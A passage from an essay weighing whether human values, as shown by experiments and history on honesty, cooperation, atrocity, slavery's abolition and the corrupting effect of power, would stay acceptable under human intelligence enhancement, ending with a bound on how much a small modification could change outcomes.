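A group's decision sometimes depends on its best member. Where a jury must be unanimous to convict, one stubborn and fair-minded juror can prevent an injustice that the other eleven would have allowed. The same population can therefore produce very different results under different rules, which is a reason to be wary of any claim about humanity's values that is made without considering its institutions.

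Small changes to a population can also affect its extremes far more than its average. Suppose callousness follows a bell curve and the top 1.2 per cent of people are dangerous. If a modification raised everyone's callousness by a fifth of a standard deviation, most people would seem much the same, but the dangerous share would rise by roughly two thirds, to about 2 per cent. A modification that left the average alone but raised the standard deviation by about 10 per cent would increase the dangerous share by nearly as much, and a survey of average values would not detect it.

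## What human conduct shows

What people do is often better evidence of their values than what they say in surveys, because it is easier to give an interviewer a flattering answer than to return a stranger's money. But values are only one of the things that affect conduct.

### From conduct to values

A shop assistant who never steals from the till may be honest, or she may fear the camera above it, believe that the manager counts the money every hour, or be so used to the routine that stealing never occurs to her. Law, incentives, information and habit can lead someone with bad values to behave well, or someone with good values to behave badly. For example, a man who opposes child labour may buy a carpet without knowing that children wove it.

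To isolate a person's values, we would want to watch her when she could gain by acting badly and was confident that nobody would find out. She would have to know how her choice affected other people, and the situation would have to be unusual enough that she wasn't just acting out of habit. Ideally, an experimenter would change one thing at a time, such as how much the victim stood to lose, and see whether the person's choice changed. Hardly any evidence meets all these conditions, and historical evidence usually meets fewer of them than experiments do.

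### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

One very large experiment comes fairly close. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes how research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. At the counter of a bank, theatre, post office, hotel or public office, an assistant told an employee he had found the wallet on the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited up to 100 days to see whether anyone wrote to the owner.

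Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money. Money increased the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets without money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one.

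Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. Witnesses, security cameras and stricter American state laws on lost property made no meaningful difference to the effect of money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of the cash, so employees weren't reporting wallets and pocketing the money.

Concern for the owner can't be the whole explanation either. Suppose a wallet holds cash *m* and a key worth *k* to its owner but nothing to anyone else, and reporting it takes effort *c*. Let *w* be the weight the employee gives to the owner's loss compared with her own gain, and *T*(*m*) the discomfort of feeling like a thief. In a simplified version of the model that Cohn and colleagues propose, she reports the wallet when

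*w*(*m* + *k*) + *T*(*m*) > *m* + *c*.

If she cares less about the owner than about herself, *w* is below 1, and an extra dollar adds more to her temptation than to her concern for him. So people would report full wallets more often only if the discomfort rose fast enough to make up the difference. In surveys, people said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. The researchers also left the key out of some wallets, which changes only *k*, and found that employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key. The employees apparently cared both about the owner and about not being thieves.

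The 299 people whom Cohn and colleagues asked to predict the American results guessed, on average, that employees would report 73 per cent of the empty wallets and 55 per cent of the fullest. A group of 279 leading economists did better, but they also failed to predict that reporting would increase with the amount of money in the wallet.

The experiment is less informative about how honest people are overall. The employees were at work, where looking after lost property may be part of the job. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site on ethics at the University of Texas, suggests that the person handing in the wallet set an example of honesty that the employee then followed. This might have raised all the rates, but it can't easily explain the difference between full and empty wallets, because employees saw the same example in both cases. Another factor could have lowered the rates, since a clerk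 who put the wallet in a drawer for its owner to collect would have counted as not reporting it. The rates also varied from 14 to 76 per cent between countries, and national wealth explained only a little of this. People nearly everywhere seem to dislike being thieves, but many other things determine how often they act on that dislike.

### Cooperation between strangers

Economists and psychologists have studied cooperation for decades with games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. When strangers play once and anonymously, neither law nor reputation gives them a reason to cooperate.

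*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American studies of such games from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants, and found a slight rise in cooperation. The estimated rise was 0.006 a year on a log-odds scale (*Supplementary Materials*), which would take a cooperation rate of 50 per cent in 1956 to about 59 per cent in 2017. The year of a study explained only 2 per cent of the variation in results, and 626 of the 660 samples consisted of college students. In one version of the analysis, the rise ended around 1999. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a larger rise from 1999 to 2019 in 254 Chinese studies of young adults.

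It isn't clear that values improved. In VU Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, Paul van Lange, one of the researchers, suggests that city dwellers depend more on strangers and gradually learn to cooperate with them. That could be a change in what they care about or in what they expect from others. Circumstances certainly have large effects, since allowing players to talk to one another made a bigger difference to cooperation than the whole American trend over 61 years.

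Still, some people seem more cooperative by disposition. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied more than 7,000 people in four countries and found that those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. But the disposition can weaken. Many people start such games willing to cooperate as long as others do. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that a significant fraction of them ended up refusing to cooperate no matter what others did, while the opposite change was rare.

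Cooperation can also decline outside the laboratory. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) reports on groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone over five years. If a group failed to repay its loan in full, every member lost access to future credit. Cooperation still declined over the long term, and the researchers attribute much of this to lapses from rational behaviour, not to clever strategy. People can therefore start with fairly cooperative values and still cooperate less and less.

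### The belief that morality is declining

Even a stable level of decency would surprise many people. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) covers 177 survey questions, asked of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019, about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said morality had got worse. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

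Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked at survey questions about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. If morality had been declining for decades, the answers should have become more negative, but they hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. In answers from nearly 4.5 million Americans, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation on average.

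People might have lowered their standards as behaviour got worse, just as drivers might keep calling traffic "heavy" while it doubles. Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of the questions were about specific acts, such as "letting a stranger go first", whose meaning has presumably not changed. They suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today and forget the bad news of the past. Consistent with this, their respondents thought that people they knew personally had improved, and that the general decline had begun around the time they were born.

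This removes one common reason for doubting present values, but it doesn't show that those values are good. A society could be equally polite in 1965 and 2020, and equally wrong about something important in both years. The questions are also about kindness, honesty and respect between people who meet, where one would expect people to be at their best.

### Killing, and who is willing to do it

Kaarel relies on the same kind of ordinary decency in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Most people think it very bad to kill another person, and would not do so in normal circumstances. Most also think it bad to steal, and especially bad to take so much that the victim can no longer live a decent life. Kaarel adds that some stages of human evolution made people kinder to unrelated strangers. These observations seem true, and they aren't trivial, since one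 can easily imagine an intelligent species whose members killed strangers whenever they benefited from it.

The difficulty is with "normal circumstances". In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and from Hamburg, received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the events from the men's later testimony. Their commander, in tears, said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The rest took part in shooting some 1,500 people in a day, though a number of them slipped away or asked to stop once the killing had begun. Browning found that fear of punishment did not explain their obedience, since nobody had documented a case of severe punishment for refusing such an order.

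Browning emphasised conformity, deference to authority and the wish not to look weak in front of comrades. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, replied that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. If Goldhagen is right, their values were terrible. On Browning's account, they may have been about as averse to killing as anyone else, but their fear of looking weak overrode that aversion. This is hardly more reassuring, because a value so easily overridden is weak, at least under that kind of pressure.

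The battalion had not selected these men for cruelty, and although they had lived under nine years of Nazi propaganda, ordinary people have taken part in mass killing elsewhere too. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Nothing like this happens in most places in most years, so the evidence is compatible with the view that most people's values are decent as long as their institutions are. But it counts heavily against the view that those values would be enough without decent institutions.

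### Farmed animals

Unlike atrocities, killing animals for food is part of normal life. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The organization reports farmed fish by weight, so there is no official count of them.

Most people think animals matter, though someone who doesn't will see nothing wrong with how farms treat them. Many countries punish cruelty to dogs, and most people would be appalled to see a neighbour keep a dog the way farms commonly keep hens or pigs. So people treat other animals very badly by a standard they already apply to dogs.

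People's shopping is still poor evidence that they don't care about farm animals. A woman who buys chicken out of habit may know little about how the birds lived, and may reasonably think that one purchase makes almost no difference to the farm. Yet she might refuse to keep a hen in a cage herself. As in the earlier case of slightly shortening many lives, people seem to have strong feelings against harming a victim in front of them, and much weaker ones against harms that they spread over many small acts and leave to someone else. Better information would help only if people already cared enough to act on it.

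### Williams's argument

The treatment of farmed animals is a known candidate for a grave moral error. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that there is probably at least one such error even if none of the practices we suspect turns out to be wrong. By a moral catastrophe he means serious wrongdoing, such as killing or enslaving people, that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the phrase more broadly, to include cases where a society loses most of the value it could have had, even if it wrongs no one.

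Williams's inductive argument starts from history. Nearly every past society we know of oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or birth, fought needless wars, or routinely used torture. Many of those responsible were sincere. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. Like them, we can see how far our values have improved but not how much further they have to go. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

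*Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), a critical reading of the paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that the paper's weakest point is its assumption that the present is like the past, because we might be the first to have arrived at the truth. But the post calls this idea arrogant and notes that most of us are unsure about many moral questions, such as how much to give to charity.

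The argument seems to depend on the same values it gives us reason to distrust, because we use our own standards when we say the Romans were wrong about slavery. But our values conflict with theirs, so if they were not badly wrong about slavery, we are badly wrong to condemn it. Either way, a large society can be confident and gravely mistaken about morality. This reasoning assumes there is something to be mistaken about, and Williams says he is writing for fellow realists. A commenter under *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a LessWrong post about his paper, objects that there is no one true frame of reference for judging a society. But as the earlier discussion of subjectivism showed, a person can reject moral realism and still think present values would change with more knowledge and reflection.

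Williams's disjunctive argument is about the number of ways to go wrong. We might be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, what we owe them besides not harming them, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, how to punish, whom we have to rescue, or what we owe to future people. On some questions, we could err in either direction. Abortion may be a catastrophe if fetuses have the same right to life as adults, but if they don't matter, society may be pressing huge numbers of women into giving up their plans for no good reason. In a footnote, Williams considers the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate mind that nobody has noticed.

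Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophic, and that these judgements are independent. The chance that none is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent, so it is more likely than not that at least one is. Williams thinks the real list is longer and that some practices on it have more than a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic.

The result depends a great deal on those assumptions. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each of the fifteen, the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 14 per cent. It also matters how the errors are related:

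| Relation between fifteen possible errors, each with a 5 per cent chance | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| All occur together or not at all | 5 per cent |
| Independent | 54 per cent |
| No two can occur together | 75 per cent |

Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, which raises the chance that we are making at least one error. But other errors probably have a common cause. If people generally care too little about anyone unlike themselves, they are likely to be wrong about foreigners, animals and future people together. A common cause lowers the chance that something is wrong, but makes things worse if something is.

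Another worry is that the disjunctive argument applies too widely. Williams says it applies even to the society of the reader's dreams, so we can't use it to judge whether our values are better or worse than anyone else's. It is a good reason not to be confident that we are innocent, but it isn't evidence of any particular fault.

A moral catastrophe does not always show that people's values are bad. Williams deliberately counts catastrophes that come from false beliefs about the facts. He notes that if the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, the American slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year (the official number is now nearer 130 million) would be a catastrophe even if pigs were only a hundredth as conscious as humans. Someone who would spare the pigs if she learned how much they felt has a false belief rather than a bad value. The argument is therefore stronger support for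 the claim that we are doing something terrible than for the claim that our values are bad.

### What would count as progress

Past societies made grave errors, but some of those societies stopped making them. It is hard to say whether this was moral progress without simply judging the past by present values. Some tests rely on those values less directly.

One test of a change in values is whether it brought people closer to standards they already accepted. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams describes progress in moral belief as a deeper understanding of concepts that people already have. In the seventeenth century, English churches collected money to ransom sailors whom North African corsairs had enslaved. Their congregations already accepted that slavery was dreadful for the sailors, but people took much longer to accept that it was equally dreadful for Africans. This test isn't enough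 alone, because the raiders in the earlier example could also come closer to their own standard by becoming more consistently cruel. It is more useful where people had already stated their principles in general terms, as Christians had when they taught that everyone should treat others as they wished to be treated.

The end of a practice is also more likely to have been an improvement if its defenders depended on false beliefs or had to silence the people it harmed. People who have lived under both the old and new arrangements are better placed to compare them than people who have known only one. None of these tests is completely neutral, since each assumes that truth, consistency or the experience of those affected ought to count. But people in very different societies accept these assumptions in at least some of their disputes, and the assumptions are much less specific than our present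 opinions about slavery.

The abolition of slavery does well on all of them. Slavery's defenders often claimed that enslaved people were contented or incapable of freedom, while laws and overseers kept those people from answering. Formerly enslaved people had lived both enslaved and free, and hardly any wanted to return to slavery. France restored slavery in its colonies in 1802, eight years after abolishing it, but Napoleon used an army to do this rather than persuading the people he enslaved.

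### Why Britain gave up slavery

Why abolition happened is a separate question. Abolition is evidence that people can correct their values if they ended slavery because they found better reasons. But if they ended it because it was no longer profitable, they might have kept it in an economy where it still was.

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that British abolition owed more to economics than to conscience. He said the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and British industrialists no longer had much use for the system that protected the colonies. In 1977 the historian Seymour Drescher disputed this, arguing that the slave trade was still profitable and the colonies still growing when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and that Britain therefore acted against its economic interest.

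Other facts are hard to explain by self-interest alone. In 1792 nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and most of them had nothing obvious to gain. Many families gave up West Indian sugar. Britain then spent decades using its navy to suppress other countries' slave trading. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the whole campaign cost the country nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for about sixty years.

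But better reasons don't explain the timing. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote to their fellow Quakers that slavery broke the rule of treating others as we want to be treated. It is hard to think of a better argument that anyone has found since. Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, 145 years later. By then the enslaved people of Haiti had won their freedom by war, and a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had helped convince politicians that slavery could not last. Kaufmann and Pape themselves attribute much of Britain's effort to the bargaining power of a religious minority in a closely divided Parliament. When Parliament did act, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

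The most plausible account is that moral arguments explain why so many people with nothing to gain wanted abolition, and that power and interest explain much of when they got it. The petitions and the sacrifice of income would be very puzzling if moral argument had no effect. But if it had been enough by itself, the Germantown letter should have achieved far more.

### Decency, error and correction

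Whether present values are "pretty good" therefore depends on which claim one has in mind.

Most people are probably decent by the standards of honesty and kindness shared in nearly all societies. They dislike stealing even when they could get away with it, often cooperate with strangers for no reward, and have not been getting worse. This holds for everyday dealings under tolerable institutions, but it doesn't show how the same people would behave with much more power or after years of propaganda. For the continuity argument to hold, a somewhat modified humanity would therefore need to preserve working institutions as well as its values.

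It is hard to believe that present values are free of grave error. If animals matter even a little, our treatment of farmed animals is a grave error, and Williams's inductive argument gives us reason to expect others even if we corrected that one. I would not put much weight on his figure of 54 per cent, but failing to see a grave error is not a good enough reason to be confident that there isn't one.

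People have corrected their errors, sometimes at considerable personal sacrifice, but it can take generations after someone has made the case. Williams thinks societies should prepare for errors they have not yet found by improving how moral and scientific ideas spread and by keeping their laws easy to change. In 1861 the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery. Too few states ratified it, but it might have made slavery far harder to end. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a society that can adopt better values quickly can adopt worse ones just as quickly, and that rigid constitutions exist partly to prevent this.

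The historical record also makes this ability look better than it is, because we can list only the errors that somebody noticed. Unnoticed errors are especially likely where the victims, like farmed animals, cannot protest.

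## What happens when people gain power or intelligence

Almost all the evidence that people are decent comes from people of ordinary ability, living among others about as strong and clever as they are. The clerks who returned lost wallets could have kept $94 at most, and the players who cooperated in laboratory games usually risked small sums. Enhancement would give people far more to gain by acting badly and leave fewer others able to stop them.

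People who behave worse after gaining power have not necessarily changed their values. A mayor who begins taking bribes may have come to care less about honesty, which would be a change in her values. But she may always have cared little, and behaved well as a clerk only because an auditor checked her books. Or she may care exactly as much as before, which was enough to resist a bribe of £100 but not one of £100,000. In all three cases, her conduct as a clerk was a poor guide to her conduct as mayor.

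### Selfish drives and corruption

Millidge thinks people have built-in drives for self-preservation, power, pleasure and status, which often set them against the common good. He also thinks moral values come mainly from culture. Societies needed their members to cooperate, so they taught unselfishness through language and upbringing, often against what each member wanted. He adds that an individual's values are fragile, and that great wealth or power tends to corrupt them over time.

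If people learned to be fair because they needed one another's help, someone who needs nobody's help has lost one reason for being fair. Similarly, David Hume in 1751 imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them or make them fear the creatures' resentment. Hume thought humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would own only what we let them keep. Unenhanced people might one day be in the same position relative to enhanced people.

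The claim about built-in drives is probably true but one-sided. Natural selection also produced devotion to children, and some kindness to strangers appears before children have had much time to learn it. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most of the eighteen-month-olds they tested helped an adult they had just met, for example by handing back a dropped object, even though they received no praise or reward.

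Many rulers with absolute power have been monstrous, which seems to support the claim that power corrupts, but people who fight their way to absolute power may have been unusually ruthless before they got it. A better test is to give power or wealth to people at random.

Lotteries make some people richer by chance. In 2023 the economist David Cesarini and colleagues compared the criminal convictions of Swedish lottery players who had won different amounts. They found no statistically significant effect of wealth on convictions, though they estimated a slight increase. Convictions are a crude measure of character, since someone can become callous without breaking the law. Still, the result is some evidence that money alone doesn't make ordinary people much worse.

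### Experiments with real power

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave power at random to business students in Switzerland. In their first experiment, 162 leaders each decided how to divide real money with one or three anonymous followers, who were in the same room but had no say in the decision. By default, the leader received slightly more than each follower. The leader could give up 10 points to make the payments equal, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points, which cost the followers 180 in total.

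More followers and more options both made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Three followers | 61 per cent | 78 per cent |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had accepted. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader would do. Only 3 per cent chose the option that took money from followers, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then appointed leaders, who each made fifteen decisions. Some leaders, chosen at random, got two more followers after the fifth decision and the more lucrative option after the tenth.

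Among leaders who had earlier rejected taking money from followers, 47 per cent of those with less power never took any in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty took less at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. Gaining power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone.

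The researchers suggest that power makes breaking a norm less uncomfortable, but unchanged values could also explain much of the result. Suppose a leader gives his followers' losses half the weight of his own gains, and feels a fixed discomfort worth 40 points whenever he takes from them. Gaining 50 points while they lose 60 is worth 50 − 30 − 40 = −20 to him, so he refuses. Gaining 150 while they lose 180 is worth 150 − 90 − 40 = 20, so he accepts. Similarly, someone who would never take 60 points from one person might take 20 from each of three. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the harm may have made it seem smaller.

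If this explanation is right, people could become much more dangerous without any value drift. Taking away the extra options would also restore their good conduct, but might not if power had changed what they cared about. Some evidence suggests that power also changes how people think. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) manipulated the same two kinds of power and found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way.

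Power might still bring out the best in some people. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the research, notes that power frees people to express themselves, so its effects may depend on what they are like. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) tested this by measuring moral identity, roughly how important being moral is to a person's sense of self. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful. People with a strong one acted less selfishly, apparently because feeling powerful made them more alert to moral considerations.

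This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty did not stop leaders from getting worse as they gained power, although honesty and moral identity are different traits. If a strong moral identity makes people use power well, then enhancing only visibly altruistic adults, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is sensible. But if these adults are like the honest leaders, they would start out better than most people and still get worse as their power grew.

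### Results that did not replicate

Much of the research on power has used priming. Experimenters asked participants to write about a time when they had power over someone, or to imagine being a boss, and then measured how they behaved, without giving them any actual power. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which 54 per cent of the manipulations used priming.

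Participants who have just written about being in charge may guess what a study is testing and behave accordingly. Khademi and colleagues tested this in an online study of 1,632 people. Some wrote about having power, while others received actual control over how to distribute lottery tickets among five people. The writing task led more participants to guess the hypothesis. Power made people describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but it had no significant effect on their choices when their earnings depended on those choices.

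The psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people primed with power were worse at taking another person's perspective. In one experiment the difference was large, at 0.77 standard deviations. Ebersole (2016) describes an attempt to repeat it at about twenty sites with 2,969 participants, where the difference was 0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the attempt as failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found a trend in the predicted direction among Americans online but not in their other samples, and their overall estimate was compatible with no effect.

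Another well-known claim was that standing in a dominant pose changes people's hormones and behaviour. In Ranehill (2015), a test with 200 participants, the poses made people say they felt more powerful but had no significant effect on hormones or on any of three behavioural tasks. The experimenter did not know which pose each participant had taken, an important precaution because experimenters who know may reveal what they expect. APS's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes five experiments on this problem.

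Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the recall method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that its effect depends on how easily the memory comes to mind. That is plausible, since someone who struggles to remember having power may end up feeling powerless. But if the effect is so easy to lose, we can learn little from it about someone who holds great power for decades.

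These failures weaken the popular idea that power makes people blind to others. Bendahan and colleagues cite the perspective-taking result to support their explanation, which has therefore lost some of its support. The doubts about priming also apply in part to the finding on moral identity, which concerns people who felt powerful. The leaders' choices over money are better evidence, because the leaders had real power and kept what they took. However, the leaders were students at one university, and Zehnder also helped write the criticism of priming, so replications by other researchers would be useful.

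### Intelligence and kindness

A more intelligent person might be kinder because she understands other people better, or she might be better at exploiting them. In the Global Preferences Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about their patience, trust, altruism and other preferences. They also asked people to rate their mathematical ability from 0 to 10, as a rough measure of cognitive ability.

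Each extra point people gave their own mathematical ability went with about 0.04 standard deviations more altruism, 0.06 more trust and 0.03 more patience. Three extra points would therefore move a person of average altruism to about the 55th percentile. Willingness to retaliate against unfair treatment rose by about as much as altruism. All these relationships are weak, and confidence might explain part of them, since people who think well of their mathematics may also think well of their generosity.

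Studies that use proper intelligence tests find an even weaker link between intelligence and kindness. In 2022 Jeromy Anglim and colleagues combined data from 162,636 people to see how intelligence relates to the five main personality traits. Intelligence correlated most strongly with openness to new ideas and experiences (0.20) and neuroticism (−0.09). Its correlation with agreeableness, which includes compassion and cooperativeness, was closer to zero, so intelligence accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between people in agreeableness. An earlier meta-analysis by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues also found hardly any relation between intelligence and callous or manipulative traits.

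Intelligence has a clearer effect on cooperation when cooperation benefits the people cooperating. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the more intelligent groups rose to almost full cooperation while the others declined. The researchers argue that intelligent players were better at giving up a quick gain to protect a valuable relationship. This is encouraging for a society of equals, but it gives no reason to expect the same restraint from someone who can cheat without losing anything later.

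The experiment with business students also included an intelligence test. More intelligent leaders took money from their followers slightly more often, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.17, but Bendahan and colleagues found no clear relation after accounting for sex, personality and other differences. This is consistent with the claim in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else.

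### Beyond the normal range

The evidence comes from people far less intelligent than those Millidge has in mind, whose IQs might exceed 300. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above average. If Anglim's 162,636 people were a representative sample, only about five of them would score at least four standard deviations above average.

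Surveys of ordinary people couldn't rule out that altruism rises with intelligence up to some point and then falls, though there is no particular reason to expect this. Suppose each standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.1 standard deviations of altruism up to an IQ of 145, and each further one subtracts 0.3. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, so a survey would find almost the same correlation as if altruism kept rising. But at an IQ of 220, altruism would be 1.2 standard deviations below average, while a straight line would predict 0.8 above.

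Differences between more and less intelligent people also don't show what raising a person's intelligence would do. Intelligent people are more likely to have had long educations and comfortable homes, which may have made them more trusting, and a child enhanced before birth might have neither.

Intelligent people today also live among others who can check what they do. A brilliant accountant who hides a fraud could be caught by other brilliant accountants. If nobody else could follow her reasoning, her intelligence would give her power over everyone who depended on her work. The experiments on power would then be more relevant to her than the correlations between intelligence and personality, although neither covers a case so extreme.

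These problems are less serious for the modest enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They say enhanced researchers would only need to be clever enough to design a safe AI, and would not have to keep their minds intact while becoming vast superintelligences. Even so, people one or two steps beyond von Neumann would be smarter than anyone a survey has covered.

### Spreading power among many people

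Kaarel's main answer to the worry about power is that no single enhanced person would have much of it. There would be many enhanced people, spread across families and countries, and they would live under existing laws. Kaarel gives the example of a law against cheating an enhanced child's parents out of their property, which would naturally also protect the Amish. Everyone would still need the same kind of environment. Enhanced people would also be expensive to create and feed, so ordinary workers would probably remain employable for a long time.

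Kaarel also thinks a few people may care so deeply about humanity that they would stay kind even if they alone became vastly more capable. But the argument for enhancement doesn't rely on finding them, because nobody on this path would become so much more capable than everyone else.

Kaarel grants that humanity would have to deal with the problem of a separate class of very intelligent people on this path. A commenter under the reply thinks such a class would probably be quite bad, but expects a continuous range of ability instead, since parents would choose different amounts of enhancement and genes only partly determine intelligence. Adoption would also be slow and visible, which would give governments time to widen access.

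Millidge imagines a different programme, with artificial wombs and a cost of roughly $100,000 per person. At that price, a trillion dollars, about the scale of investment in AI data centres, could produce ten million enhanced people a year. A government or company that paid for this might also decide who raised the children and what they learned. Kaarel's safeguards depend on ordinary parents having the children, which the technology does not guarantee.

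Yudkowsky and Soares would deliberately give up dispersal by gathering a small team in a single institution. They accept that the ordinary problems of keeping people to a common purpose matter much more when the group is creating a superintelligence. Choosing better people could reduce the danger, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice if the choice had been wrong.

### Whether the baseline includes a balance of power

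King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home and needed the cooperation of an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, where he answered to almost nobody. His agents there took hostages, killed people and mutilated them to force villagers to collect rubber. Nothing comparable happened in Belgium during his reign. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues that the two systems of government explain this difference better than racism does, though probably both mattered. Either way, someone who knew only how Leopold ruled Belgium would have badly misjudged what he was willing to do.

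Good conduct is therefore evidence about the combination of people's values and the balance of power. A defender of the continuity argument has to show that enhancement would leave both roughly unchanged. This is harder than preserving formal institutions, because a parliament can keep all its procedures and still lose control of someone whose plans its members cannot understand.

Power can also shift suddenly when abilities change only a little. Suppose one side in a conflict is 10 per cent stronger than the other, though their values may be identical. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, the stronger side wins 52 per cent of the time. If that chance is proportional to the twentieth power of strength, as it might be where small advantages compound, the stronger side wins 87 per cent of the time.

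A balance of power does not protect everyone either. James Madison defended the US Constitution in 1788 by arguing that each branch of government should have the means and the motive to resist the others, because men are not angels. The arrangement restrained officials but left hundreds of thousands of people in slavery, because they had no share in the power it balanced. Enhanced people might likewise restrain one another and still treat everyone else badly. Ordinary people would need votes, property and legal rights that the enhanced could not easily take away, and enough enhanced allies to help defend them.

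A defender could reply, with some justification, that people value these limits, so the balance of power is already part of human values. Most people hate tyranny, and nearly all the students said that a responsible leader would not enrich himself at his followers' expense. But they said so before they knew who would lead, and most of those who later had power broke the rule. Their earlier judgement was a better standard for the leaders' conduct than anything the leaders might have said while taking the money. If enhanced people are likely to behave the same way, everyone should agree on the limits to their power before anyone knows who will be enhanced.

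## How much a small modification can change

Limits on power matter partly because they limit the harm that a small fault in someone's values can do. The continuity argument assumes that this harm will be small. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Kaarel calls an entity's values a "kinda-smooth function" of its structure, but a smooth function can be very steep, so a small change in structure could still change the values a lot.

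### A limit on the damage

Besides the function *V*, which takes the make-up of a person or population to their values, the continuity argument needs a second function, *Q*, which takes those values to how good the outcome is when people act on them. Suppose that changing someone's make-up by one unit never changes their values by more than *L*₁ units, and that changing values by one unit never changes the outcome by more than *L*₂ points. (Mathematicians call such limits Lipschitz constants.) A modification of size *d* then changes values by at most *L*₁ × *d*, so it makes the outcome worse by at most

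*L*₁ × *L*₂ × *d*.

If present values lead to an outcome *m* points above the lowest acceptable level, every modification up to size *m*/(*L*₁ × *L*₂) is safe.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Outcomes score from 0 to 100, the lowest acceptable score is 60, and present values lead to a score of 70, so *m* is 10. One unit of make-up is a genetic change that raises intelligence by one standard deviation. If *L*₁ is 0.5 and *L*₂ is 4, each unit lowers the score by at most 2 points, so raising intelligence by up to five standard deviations is safe. If *L*₂ is 40 instead, the safe limit is half a standard deviation.

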